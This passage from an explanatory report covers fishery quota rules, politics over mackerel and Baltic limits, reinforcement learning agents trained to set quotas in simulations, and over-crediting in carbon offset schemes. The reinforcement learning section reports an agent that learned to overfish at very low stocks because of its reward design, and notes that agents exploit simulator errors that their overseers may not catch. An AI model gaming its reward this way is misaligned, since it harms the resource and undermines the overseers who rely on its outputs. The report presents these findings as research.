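With r at 5 per cent and δ at 3 per cent, the bracket equals 0.4 and the best stock is 20 per cent of K. If K is again 100,000 tonnes, an owner who keeps the stock at 50,000 tonnes can catch 1,250 tonnes a year for ever. An owner who fishes it down to 20,000 gets 30,000 tonnes at once. Investing the proceeds at 3 per cent earns the value of 900 tonnes a year, and the smaller stock still supplies 800. The second owner therefore receives the value of 1,700 tonnes a year, compared with 1,250 for the first.

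If δ is equal to or greater than r, the formula gives zero or less, and the most profitable plan is to catch every fish. Even when few fish remain and the stock grows at its fastest rate, it grows no faster than the money from selling them would if invested. This holds even if the owner plans ahead, is well informed and has no competitors for the fish. Animals that breed slowly are most at risk because their r is low.

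The cost of fishing usually protects the last fish, because each tonne takes longer to catch as a stock thins out, until further fishing runs at a loss. This protection is weaker where fish crowd together as their numbers fall, as northern cod did, because boats can still catch them cheaply. The owner in Clark's model values the stock only as a source of later catches, so the profit calculation leaves out any other reason for wanting fish in the sea.

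*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes an extreme version of this owner among the programs it tests, one that accounts only for the present period, to reproduce the collapse that textbooks describe. The simulated fishery has a maximum sustainable yield of 1 unit from a stock of 5. A fixed rule that takes 0.5 units every period, with no learning, keeps the fishery going.

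### From estimate to catch limit

A harvest control rule is a formula agreed in advance that turns an estimate of the stock into a catch limit. A common design has three settings: a lower threshold, an upper threshold and a maximum fishing rate. Suppose managers choose 20,000 tonnes, 60,000 tonnes and 20 per cent. They would then set each year's catch limit as follows.

1. Scientists survey the stock and estimate its size.
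2. If the estimate is 60,000 tonnes or more, the fishing rate is 20 per cent.
3. If it is below 20,000 tonnes, the rate is zero and the fishery closes.
4. Between the thresholds, the rate rises in a straight line from zero to 20 per cent.
5. Managers multiply the rate by the estimate to get the catch limit.

| Estimated stock (tonnes) | Fishing rate | Catch limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 20% | 16,000 |
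| 60,000 | 20% | 12,000 |
| 50,000 | 15% | 7,500 |
| 40,000 | 10% | 4,000 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 1,500 |
| 20,000 | 0% | 0 |

The sloping part makes the rule cautious when the stock is low, but it also magnifies errors in the stock estimate. If the true stock is 30,000 tonnes and scientists estimate 60,000, the limit is 12,000 tonnes instead of 1,500, or eight times what it should be. Under a flat rate of 20 per cent, the same error would only double the limit. Such a rule would have prevented the minister's choice in 1989, but it would not have corrected the overestimates made in earlier years.

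Many rules also limit how much the quota can change from year to year, so that crews and fish plants can plan. Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet* reports that the recommended catch of blue whiting in the north-east Atlantic rose by 25 per cent for 2027, the largest annual increase that the stock's long-term plan permits.

Scientists compare quota rules in simulation, usually called management strategy evaluation, because they can't test two rules on the same fishery under identical conditions. They build several artificial fisheries that differ in whatever is uncertain about the real one, such as how fast the fish grow or how much catch goes unreported. In each simulated year, a program surveys the artificial stock with realistic errors, applies the rule to the survey result and removes the catch. Each run covers decades, and the program repeats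 the runs with different random events. One rule might average 9,000 tonnes a year but let the stock fall below a danger level in 20 of 100 runs, while another averages 8,000 tonnes and does so in 3. People then choose between the rules, and they have usually helped decide what the simulation measures. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design* that the method can only find the best of the rules somebody thought to include.

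The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna, whose members include Japan and Australia, adopted its first rule for setting quotas in 2011, after decades of heavy fishing had left only a small fraction of the spawning stock. Its current rule, the Cape Town Procedure of 2019, sets quotas for three years at a time from three measurements. The first is the catch rate of longline boats. For the second, scientists record the DNA of young fish before releasing them, then look for it in later catches. For the third, they estimate the number of adults from how many close relatives turn up in tissue samples. The second and third depend much less than the catch rate on where skippers choose to fish. The commission tuned the rule in simulation to give an even chance of restoring the stock to 30 per cent of its original reproductive capacity by 2035. No single decision may change the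 quota by more than 3,000 tonnes, and the quota for 2024–26 rose by that maximum, from 17,647 to 20,647 tonnes.

The commission can also suspend the formula. Each year its scientists check for "exceptional circumstances", meaning evidence that the fishery has moved outside the range the simulations covered. Examples include fewer young fish than in any simulated year, a failed survey, or new research that overturns an assumption about the tuna's biology. The scientists then judge how serious the problem is and advise whether the quota should stand. Such a clause is hard to write because loose wording lets the negotiators reopen the quota whenever they dislike the result, while strict wording can leave a faulty rule in force.

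### Ministers, negotiators and mackerel

Governments adopted formulas partly to restrain their own ministers and negotiators, who often have the same reasons to delay a quota cut as Canada's minister had with northern cod. Any case for letting people overrule a formula has to address this.

For 2027, EU ministers set higher limits than the European Commission had proposed for four Baltic Sea fish stocks. The Commission wanted to cut the by-catch limits, which cover fish caught by accident, by 88 per cent for western cod, 51 per cent for eastern cod and 45 per cent for western herring. All three stocks are in poor condition, and commercial boats have not been allowed to target them for several years. Ministers kept the existing limits, according to 24Kurier's *Państwa UE uzgodniły kwoty połowowe na Bałtyku na 2027 r*. These limits are small, at 266 tonnes for western cod and 430 tonnes for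 eastern cod, and a very low by-catch limit can stop boats from fishing for healthier species. At the same meeting, ministers raised the limit for central Baltic herring by 71 per cent, compared with the 49 per cent the Commission had proposed. The Council of the EU described the new limit as still lower than scientists had advised, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict*.

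No single government sets the mackerel catch in the north-east Atlantic. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) recommends a total, and the coastal states have to divide it. For 2026 the EU provisionally worked from a limit of 156,921 tonnes, which was 90 per cent of the ICES figure, so ICES must have advised about 174,000. In December 2025 the UK, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland agreed among themselves on a total of 299,010 tonnes and claimed 79.45 per cent of it. Their share is about 237,600 tonnes, more than ICES had advised for all the states together. These figures come from Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing*, which reports a complaint by the EU fishing industry's lobby.

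Russia set a quota of 67,548 tonnes. Together with the four states' share, this came to about 305,000 tonnes, excluding any catch by the EU or Greenland. That was about 75 per cent above the advice and more than the four states' own total. The European Commission, in a statement reproduced in Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026), attributes the stock's critical condition to years of overfishing, "particularly by the Russian Federation". The EU industry complained mainly about the four states. Both accounts come from competitors for the same fish, and the figures partly support each.

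Some enforcement followed. In June 2026 the other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, voted to limit Russia's mackerel catch there to 1,495 tonnes. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports that the EU had already turned away vessels carrying more than that from its ports over the summer. Russia objected to the measure, which does not apply in Russian waters.

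For 2027, ICES recommends 352,938 tonnes, an increase of 102 per cent, after the spawning stock recovered above a critical threshold. The regional commission adopted that figure as the total by majority vote, with Russia against, as Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год* reports. It set aside 1,765 tonnes for Russia. But Fishnews' *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди* cites a group of 58 companies that buy or process these fish, which complains that states have agreed totals in the past and then set national quotas that together exceed them. According to the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, combined catches of mackerel, blue whiting and herring exceeded the advice by about 7.5 million tonnes over the past decade. All three fisheries have lost its certificate.

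A more accurate formula would not have changed much of this, because the states had the scientists' number every year but had not agreed who should catch less. A rule can restrain negotiators only once they have accepted how it will affect their own boats. The tuna commission's members had already agreed how to divide the quota, so a change in the total did not reopen the whole dispute.

### Training a program to set the quota

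The ecologist Carl Boettiger and his group at the University of California, Berkeley, have used reinforcement learning to search for the harvest rule itself. A program called an agent plays the manager of a simulated fishery. At each step, usually a year, the agent observes the state, such as the size of the stock, takes an action, which is how much to harvest, and receives a reward, typically the tonnes caught. At first its choices are close to random. Over thousands or millions of steps, training adjusts the agent's neural network to favour choices that led to a high total reward. The trained network is a harvest control rule that takes stock sizes as input and outputs a harvest. The designer also sets a discount factor, the weight on reward one step later, which serves the same purpose as Clark's discount rate, δ. A rate of 3 per cent corresponds to a factor of about 0.97.

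*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) first tests a reinforcement learning agent on a fishing problem that mathematicians had already solved. For a single stock with random growth, the best rule is constant escapement, which means always leaving the same amount of fish in the water, catching everything above that amount, and closing the fishery when the stock is below it. The agent was not given the growth equation, yet its total catch across 100 simulated runs was indistinguishable from the optimum. It left slightly more fish in the sea than necessary, and its choices were furthest from the optimum at very large stock sizes, which were rare in its training.

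Lapeyrolerie and colleagues then compared the agent's quotas with the historical catches of Argentine hake between 1986 and 2014. The stock fell sharply over that period, and catches fell only in proportion to it. The agent would have set much lower quotas and eventually closed the fishery. They acknowledge that no one knows whether the hake would have recovered. Any rule that stops fishing below a similar threshold would also have closed the fishery, so the comparison is stronger evidence for strict rules than for machine learning.

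The 2023 experiments used fisheries that were harder to manage. In the most complex one, two species competed for resources, a third preyed on both, and boats caught only the first two. The growth rate of one harvested species halved over the first hundred years, as a crude stand-in for climate change. The agent observed all three stocks and chose a fishing rate for each harvested species. Its reward was the weight of the catch. If any stock fell below 0.05, roughly 90 to 95 per cent below its natural level, the run ended early with a penalty of 100 divided by the number of years elapsed. Otherwise the run lasted 200 years.

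Montealegre-Mora and colleagues compared the agent with constant escapement and a constant fishing rate, both tuned to maximise reward in the same simulator. With one species, the agent learned a policy close to constant escapement. With three species, one of them harvested, all the rules did about equally well. With two harvested species, the agent earned more reward than either fixed rule, and far fewer of its runs ended in near-extinction. Lowering the constant rate also prevented most near-extinctions but reduced the catch considerably.

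Most of the collapses involved the predator, which nobody was fishing. The fixed rules did not account for it, but the agent reduced fishing on the other two species when the predator became scarce, because the penalty covered all three species. A reward based on the catch alone would have given the agent much less reason to do this, since the predator adds nothing to the catch and eats fish that boats could sell. This fits the report's earlier argument about omitted features, because the designers protected the predator by including it in the objective.

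They also had to decide how heavily to penalise a near-extinction. The penalty is 100 in the first year, 2 in the fiftieth and 0.5 in the last. Under logistic growth a harvested species can supply at most about 0.25 a year, so a collapse late in a run loses the agent only the equivalent of a few years' catch, plus whatever the remaining years would have yielded. The agent could not time its overfishing for the end of a run, because it observed the stocks but not the date. In the one-species fishery, however, it learned to fish hard at some very low stock levels. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues think this came from early training, when collapse was often close and catching the remaining fish earned more reward than leaving them. Clark's owner follows similar reasoning. The behaviour probably persisted because the trained agent seldom let the stock fall that low, so it had little chance to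 unlearn it.

The 2025 experiments more closely resemble a real fishery, that of the freshwater walleye in Alberta's lakes. Walleye occasionally produce an enormous year class, 10 to 30 times the usual size in this simulation. The simulated survey measured the stock and the average weight of the fish with errors of around 10 per cent. The researchers compared two agents, one that observed only the stock and one that also observed average weight, with a constant rate, a default precautionary rule recommended by the Canadian government, and a version of that rule whose three settings a computer had tuned. The researchers trained or tuned the rules separately for each goal. The table gives average scores over 500 runs of 1,000 years each.

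| Rule | Total catch | Catch of large, older fish only |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 237 | 96 |
| Default precautionary rule | 229 | 91 |
| Tuned precautionary rule | 253 | 89 |
| Agent, stock only | 250 | 93 |
| Agent, stock and average weight | 249 | 127 |

When the reward was total catch, the differences between rules were small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 25 in either direction. A tuned formula with three settings did as well as a neural network with thousands. The default rule came last, but caution in itself did not raise the score. When only trophy fish counted, the agent that observed average weight scored about 30 per cent more than any other rule. It waited for a large year class to grow up, caught as much as three-quarters of the vulnerable fish within a short period, and then stopped fishing for years at a time. This might suit anglers who want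 a large fish, but it would ruin a processing plant that needs a steady supply. A third version of the reward, which favoured steady catches, produced nearly constant fishing rates. The choice of reward mattered more than the choice of algorithm, and a later section discusses who should choose the reward.

### When the simulated fishery is wrong

Researchers call most of these agents "model-free" because the agents choose a harvest without using any equations. But they are trained entirely in simulators, whose equations scientists first have to fit to data from a real fishery. An agent can exploit an error in its simulator as easily as a real feature of the stock.

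The group's published tests barely address this problem. In 2023 Montealegre-Mora and colleagues changed the simulator's settings at random, by up to about 20 per cent in a typical case, and the agent still outperformed constant escapement. But they trained a new agent for each altered fishery, so the test shows that the method works in many simulated fisheries, not how well an agent trained in one would do in another. The 2023 agents also had perfect measurements of every stock. The walleye agents could handle noisy surveys, but the fishery in their final test followed the same equations as the one they had trained in.

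*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) shows how badly a wrong model can mislead a manager, using conventional optimisation instead of a trained agent. Boettiger simulated an ecosystem with three species of herring, plus striped bass and cormorants that eat them. The manager gave equal weight to conserving cormorants and to the harvests, and used one of two simplified models to choose the best fixed fishing effort. Model A forecast the numbers of bass and cormorants much more accurately than Model B, which forecast them poorly. Yet managing by Model B achieved nearly the best possible result, while managing by Model A achieved 38 per cent of it, and bass and cormorants declined steadily.

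A second example, with a single stock, shows how this can happen. The best policy here depends mainly on the stock size at which growth peaks. Suppose the true values are r = 0.4 and K = 100,000 tonnes, and a model has the right K but sets r at 0.2. It will underestimate growth every year, but managers who use it will still correctly keep 50,000 tonnes in the water. Another model may follow the true growth curve closely at the stock sizes managers usually see but peak at too small a stock size, and managers who use it will overfish. In Boettiger's simulation, a manager who started out 99 per cent sure of the first model switched to the second after a single round of new data.

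An agent trained in the harmful model's simulator would presumably learn to overfish in the same way, since it learns whatever the simulator rewards. Its human overseers would have little reason to step in. Under the harmful model, stocks and catches were poor but matched the predictions, so the manager took them for the best available. A clause on exceptional circumstances would not help either, because it applies only when observations fall outside the expected range.

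Boettiger suggests that managers try actions that none of their models recommends, such as an experimental cut in the quota. The stock would then grow to sizes at which the faulty model's errors become visible. Fishers would have to give up part of their catch to test a model that appears to be working. Another proposal is to train agents across many different simulators, so that they learn rules that work tolerably in all of them. The group did not try this in the 2023 experiments, run on two commercial graphics cards, because it takes far more computing power. Somebody would still have to think of the right range of fisheries to simulate. Boettiger does not claim to know how common the trap is in practice, and his examples show only that better forecasts do not guarantee better decisions.

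### What authorities use today

These agents have been tested only in simulations, and none of the papers reports an authority that uses one to set quotas. According to the walleye study, managers in Alberta set catch limits from indicators collected in autumn netting surveys. The closest system in use is for duck hunting. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US Fish and Wildlife Service has regulated duck hunting since 1995 with a set of competing population models. Each year the Service compares the models' predictions with new counts, gives more weight to the models that did better, and uses the result to set the hunting rules. This method optimises with explicit models, which officials can inspect, and does not use reinforcement learning. It has begun to have problems because the climate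 is changing and the population models do not include climate.

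## Carbon credits: counted tonnes and real reductions

A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has removed from the atmosphere or kept out of it, compared with what would have happened without the project. The developer can measure what happened with the project but has to estimate what would have happened without it. This estimate is called the baseline, and no later observation can confirm it, whereas the US Fish and Wildlife Service can test its duck models against the next count of ducks.

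Companies and governments buy credits to make up for their own emissions. The public goal is less greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, and the proxy is the number of credits. An oil refinery in California, for example, can buy credits from a forest owner and then emit more than the law would otherwise allow. If the owner changed nothing in return, the atmosphere ends up with more carbon dioxide than if nobody had sold the credits.

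### The calculation

Crediting methods differ in detail but share one formula:

credits = baseline emissions − measured emissions − deductions.

Projects that protect tropical forest are usually called REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. Many of them sell credits under a standard run by Verra, an American non-profit.

1. The developer forecast how much forest people would clear each year without the project. The forecast usually came from past clearing in a "reference area" that the developer had chosen.
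2. An auditor checked the forecast against Verra's rules, and Verra registered the project.
3. The developer measured how much forest people actually cleared.
4. The developer subtracted the measured loss from the forecast and multiplied the difference by the carbon in each hectare.
5. The developer made deductions for leakage, which is clearing that moves elsewhere, and set some credits aside as insurance against fires and later clearing.
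6. An auditor checked the result, and Verra issued the credits.

Suppose a forest loses 400 hectares a year, with or without a project, and each cleared hectare releases 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Deductions take 20 per cent. The table shows what the project earns under three baselines.

| Baseline loss (hectares a year) | Measured loss | Loss "avoided" | Tonnes | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
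| 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 300,000 | 240,000 |

Only the first row is correct, because the project has not saved any trees. Raising the baseline by 100 hectares earns as many credits as saving 100 hectares of forest and costs far less than patrols or payments to farmers.

A small error in the baseline can greatly inflate an honest project's credits too. If a project cuts the annual loss from 500 hectares to 400, a baseline of 550, only 10 per cent too high, increases its credits by half. The deductions are also estimates. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*, cite a review of 75 projects whose leakage deductions averaged 2.6 per cent for activities that move elsewhere and 4.4 per cent for market effects. In research on the forest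 sector, the average estimate of leakage is 39.6 per cent, though individual estimates vary enormously.

### HFC-23: producing waste in order to destroy it

The Clean Development Mechanism, created under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, let developed countries meet part of their climate targets with credits from projects in developing countries. Wara (2008), in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, calls it the first global attempt to use a market to address a global environmental problem of this kind. According to a Macmillan textbook, more than 40 per cent of the credits went to 19 factories, most of them in China and India, that made the coolant HCFC-22. Many supporters had expected the mechanism to pay for wind and solar power.

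Making HCFC-22 produces a waste gas, HFC-23. Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007), a news report on an article Wara had just published in *Nature*, put HFC-23's warming effect at about 12,000 times that of carbon dioxide. Burning one tonne of it could therefore earn roughly 12,000 credits. SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction* cites a 2006 New York Times report on a plant in the Chinese city of Quzhou, where a $5 million incinerator would earn about $500 million in credits.

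The baseline was the gas that a plant would otherwise have released, so a plant that produced more waste could claim a higher baseline. For example, a plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of coolant a year and produces 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of coolant can earn about 3.6 million credits. If its engineers improve the process and cut the waste to 2 tonnes per 100, it earns 2.4 million, a third fewer.

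Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used monitoring data from registered projects to test whether plants responded to this incentive. He found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they could not claim credits for it. The rules capped how much coolant production could count towards credits. But the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in a response to the World Bank (EIA, 2010) that several plants produced exactly the eligible amount each year. It said these plants had produced less, or more variable amounts, before credits were available.

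This is the cobra-effect form of adversarial Goodhart, and the coolant factories were in much the same position as the rat farmers of Hanoi. Carbon Market Watch (2011) reports that the scheme's board suspended the crediting method in 2010 after a United Nations panel confirmed major loopholes. The board later revised the method, but most plants never used the new version because demand for credits had disappeared.

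Yet HFC-23 credits look fairly good compared with most others. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues estimate in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024) that 68 per cent of them represented real reductions. A factory has no commercial reason to burn its waste gas unless somebody pays or forces it to, so the payments caused most of the destruction. The estimate rests on the few plants that had periods without credits for comparison. Conservative parts of the rules left some real reductions uncredited, which offset some of the excess credits.

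### California: a regional average as the baseline

One response to inflated project claims is to let a regulator set the baseline by formula, as California did in its cap-and-trade programme. The programme limits emissions from large polluters but allows them to use some offset credits. Most of the credits come from "improved forest management", in which owners promise to keep more carbon in their trees, for example by delaying a harvest.

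Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, studied the credits that forest projects receive at the start. The number depends on the difference between the carbon now in the forest and a baseline, the average carbon the forest would hold over the next 100 years without the project. Owners model the baseline themselves, but the regulator does not let it fall below "common practice", the average carbon stock of similar forest in the region. Nearly all the owners modelled a baseline at or close to that minimum, which earned them the most credits.

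The regional averages combine forests that naturally hold very different amounts of carbon. Suppose half of a region's forest is dense, with 150 tonnes an acre, and half is sparse, with 50. The average is 100. The owner of an ordinary dense forest then receives 50 credits an acre before deductions without having done anything, while an owner of sparse forest who has built up the stock to 90 tonnes an acre receives none at the start.

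Badgley and colleagues recalculated the averages for 65 projects by matching each project's mix of tree species to government survey plots of the same forest type. These projects had received 102.1 million credits at the start. They estimated that 30.0 million of these credits, or 29.4 per cent, were excess, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 20.5 to 38.6 million. The excess credits were worth about $410 million at market prices of the time.

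This is partly regressional Goodhart. Carbon above the regional average reflects both careful management and natural richness, so selecting for high scores often selects forests that are naturally rich in carbon. The problem is also adversarial, because developers know more about a forest than the regulator does and can enrol land that naturally holds more carbon than the average. Economists call this adverse selection, and it can happen without anyone making a false statement.

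The figure of 29.4 per cent covers only the error in the averages. Badgley and colleagues did not question the owners' claims that they would have logged down to the average without credits. Other researchers questioned those claims. In a study described by Probst and colleagues, they compared 90 such projects across the United States with similar land outside the programme and found no statistically significant effect on harvests overall over the first five years. Harvest rates on the enrolled land had already been lower for decades.

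### Avoided deforestation: what the control areas showed

Researchers have tried to estimate how much tropical forest would have been lost without a carbon project by measuring losses in comparable forest that no project protects. Thales West, an environmental scientist, and colleagues first did this in 2020 for 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon. Brazil's government had strengthened its forest policies in 2004, and deforestation fell sharply until 2012. The projects' baselines relied on the higher deforestation rates of earlier years, so their developers could claim credits for a decline that government policy had largely caused.

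Only one of those 12 baselines, for a project on the land of the Suruí people, followed a trend similar to that of the control areas. Its developers had drawn on local indigenous knowledge and tested their model properly. But the project failed because illegal miners and cattle ranchers moved into the territory.

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, extended the comparison to 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia. They used a method called synthetic control:

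1. Place circles the size of the project at random across the country, and keep those with similar features and similar clearing in the surrounding land.
2. Find the weighted mix of these circles that best reproduces the project's deforestation before it began.
3. Follow the same mix after the project begins, and treat its deforestation as what would have happened without the project.

Twenty-six sites remained after poor matches were discarded. Six showed some evidence of reduced deforestation, including half of the sites in Peru. None of the six was in the three African countries. The developers of the 18 projects with enough public data had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. Replacing their baselines with the control areas left 5.5 million credits, or 6.2 per cent of that total. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their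 own emissions. The version published in *Science* later that year, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (2023), reached the same overall conclusion.

Deforestation in these six countries had not dropped as it had in Brazil, so a change in government policy could not explain most of the gap. West and colleagues suggest three other causes: poor forecasts, baselines that stayed fixed for ten years while conditions changed, and deliberate inflation. Selection can inflate a baseline even when every forecast is made honestly. If a developer can choose among five defensible reference areas that imply annual losses of between 400 and 1,000 hectares, the highest figure is likely to be an overestimate. This is regressional Goodhart again, and it is also adversarial Goodhart when the developer knows what the choice will earn.

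### The dispute over the controls

In January 2023 the Guardian reported, based partly on this research, that more than 90 per cent of Verra's rainforest credits were worthless. Verra replied in a technical review that West and colleagues had matched their control areas on superficial features such as slope and distance to towns, and had ignored forest type, farming practices and access to markets. It also argued that developers choose sites because they are under threat, whereas the controls probably faced little threat of clearing, so comparing the two would make successful projects look useless.

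In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed case against the assessment and called for it to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one belonged to a Verra advisory group. Their best example is a project in dense rainforest in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Three of its four control areas were mostly savanna, and the fourth was more than 600 kilometres away. The project was meant to stop a logging concession from becoming active, and its whole area lay within that concession, but none of the control areas were in a logging concession.

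Mitchard and colleagues also tested how well the controls had tracked the projects before they began. The controls failed at 24 of 30 sites under stricter tests than West and colleagues had used. When Mitchard and colleagues removed one filter from the procedure, seven results reversed. A Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

Another objection concerns the satellite data. Suppose the data detect a share R_d of real clearing and wrongly mark a share R_f of standing forest as cleared. If both shares are the same in the project and its control, then

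measured difference = true difference × (R_d − R_f).

For dry African forests, Mitchard and colleagues take R_d as 0.19 and R_f as 0.08 from another study. With these values, a project that saved 1,000 hectares would appear to have saved 110. In wet tropical forest, where the values are 0.83 and 0.002, it would appear to have saved about 830. The correction for dry forest is hard to accept at face value because, applied to the average result for the African projects, it implies that they saved more forest than their own baselines had predicted people would clear.

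Mitchard and colleagues also found two calculation errors. West and colleagues had compared real reductions with the 89 million credits that developers expected before they started, instead of the 65 million that Verra issued. They had also used the wrong period when converting hectares into tonnes. Correcting both errors raises the share of real credits from 6.1 per cent, the figure in the *Science* version, to 9.8 per cent. Mitchard and colleagues concede that this is still far from 100 per cent, so their case depends on the data and the controls.

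Calyx Global's *The REDD controversy* defends the original work, arguing that a control need not resemble a project in every way if its rate and pattern of clearing match. Calyx Global rates carbon credits, so it has a commercial interest in how buyers judge them. West and his co-authors had already found similar results when they repeated the analysis with controls chosen by another technique, and with sites where a project had not yet started.

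In their 2025 article, West and colleagues accept that such comparisons are sensitive to the choice of method and that none is definitive, but they argue that the developers' baselines are worse. Among nine projects whose forecasting models had been checked against past deforestation, the best scored 11.7 per cent for accuracy and three scored below 1 per cent. They also reject Verra's claim that baselines draw on local knowledge, saying that developers almost always build them from satellite images without asking local people.

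### Newer tests

*A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, which Guizar-Coutiño and others published in 2022, compared 40 projects with matched patches of forest and found that the projects had reduced deforestation by 47 per cent. Verra cites this result with approval, but it is compatible with heavy over-crediting because deforestation was low to begin with. In a forest of 100,000 hectares, for example, cutting annual deforestation from 0.4 to 0.2 per cent halves the loss but saves only 200 hectares a year. A developer who claimed to have saved 1,000 hectares that year would have sold about five credits for every real one.

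*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects. It found that 36 had slowed deforestation, though few of the individual reductions were statistically significant. Together, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95 per cent confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). For individual projects, the ratio averaged 4.1. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru had claimed too little.

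Swinfield and colleagues also tested the objection that independent researchers using satellite data miss clearing that developers detect. In 36 project areas, a European satellite dataset showed more deforestation than the developers had reported, with a median of 0.26 per cent a year compared with 0.17, which is evidence against the objection. But Swinfield and colleagues could not make the same comparison in the reference areas, and their dataset was not the one Mitchard and colleagues had criticised.

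The evidence on the reference areas is more direct. In the 17 projects with usable maps, these areas were easier to reach and less forested than the projects they were meant to represent. For one Peruvian project, the average travel time was 13.8 hours in the reference area and 25.5 hours in the project. People tend to clear forest that is easier to reach, so a forecast based on the reference area will exaggerate the threat to the project. Median deforestation during the projects was 0.69 per cent a year in the reference areas and 0.41 per cent in the matched controls, though the difference was not statistically significant.

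The remaining complaint is that the controls miss local threats. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, asked how strong a missing factor would have to be to explain the gap. Statisticians answered a similar question about smoking. R. A. Fisher had suggested that a genetic trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer, and they showed that the trait would have to be about nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the whole difference in risk.

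Across 23 forest projects, developers claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues estimated. Five projects claimed less than the estimate. The strongest known factor in the data was accessibility, measured by travel time to the nearest town. If the estimates missed another factor as strong as accessibility, the number of projects without over-crediting would rise from five to 10. A missing factor three times as strong would raise it to 17, but no one has identified a factor that strong.

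The 2026 papers share several authors, and West is a co-author of the first, so the tests are not fully independent of the work they support. Still, the main objections now have quantitative answers. Mitchard and colleagues were probably right that one project's estimate can vary widely with the method, but every evaluation in Swinfield's synthesis shows large over-crediting for the projects as a group.

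The problem extends beyond forests. Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which covered 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued under the main schemes. They estimated that about 812 million of these credits did not represent real reductions.

| Type of project | Estimated share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destruction of HFC-23 | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
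| Destruction of SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Improved forest management in the US | 0% |

Probst and colleagues entered zero where studies found no statistically significant effect, but such a finding doesn't show that there was no effect. The result for wind farms is easy to explain, though, because credits bring in little compared with electricity sales and so seldom decide whether an investor builds one.

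### Repairs to the baseline

Under VM0048, Verra's new method for avoided deforestation, developers no longer choose the reference area. Verra uses recent deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, such as a country or province, to forecast the total for the next few years. It then divides this total among patches of forest using a risk map based on features such as distance from the forest edge. If the forecast is 10,000 hectares a year and the map places 4 per cent of the risk on a project's land, the project's baseline is 400 hectares a year. Calyx Global reports that Verra has also cut the life of a baseline from ten years to six.

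A central map prevents developers from choosing a favourable reference area, and the baselines in a jurisdiction cannot add up to more than its forecast. But developers still choose which land to enrol. If two patches look equally threatened on the map but one is a swamp that nobody would farm, a developer who knows this can enrol the swamp. California's regional averages have the same weakness, but a map that captures real threats more closely will reduce it. The forecast can also be wrong for every project at once, as it would have been in Brazil after 2004.

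A "dynamic" baseline avoids that second problem by using satellite images to measure clearing in control areas while the project runs. If a new government halts deforestation everywhere, the baseline falls too. Verra already uses matched controls in a newer method for managed forests, although it rejects the way West and colleagues built theirs. Good controls can be hard to find, as the Congolese project shows, and they may not last as long as the project. A developer might also profit if someone cleared the control land. Investors bear more risk because nobody knows in advance how many credits a project will earn.

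Buyers can also look for a quality label from the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an independent governance body. The Council assesses crediting programmes and methods, and in November 2024 it approved VM0048 and two methods for crediting whole jurisdictions. Approval means that the rules meet the Council's criteria, but it is not an estimate of how many tonnes a particular project has saved. According to West and colleagues' 2025 article, technical experts resigned from the Council after controversial decisions about REDD+ methods.

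Swinfield and colleagues consider it critical to move the assessment to people without a financial stake and to limit developers' choices, but they don't think these changes are enough. They want certifiers to issue credits only after comparing the measured outcome with a credible control. Their evidence, like that of Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, comes from projects under the older methods, so it can't show how well VM0048 works in practice.

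### What auditors decide, and who pays them

Even with a central baseline, auditors still have to judge the project's boundaries, its measurements of clearing and carbon, its deductions for leakage, and whether it would have gone ahead without credits. Carbon measurement alone leaves considerable room for judgement. Probst and colleagues cite a study of 12 projects in which developers' estimates of carbon per hectare were 23 to 30 per cent higher than values in the scientific literature.

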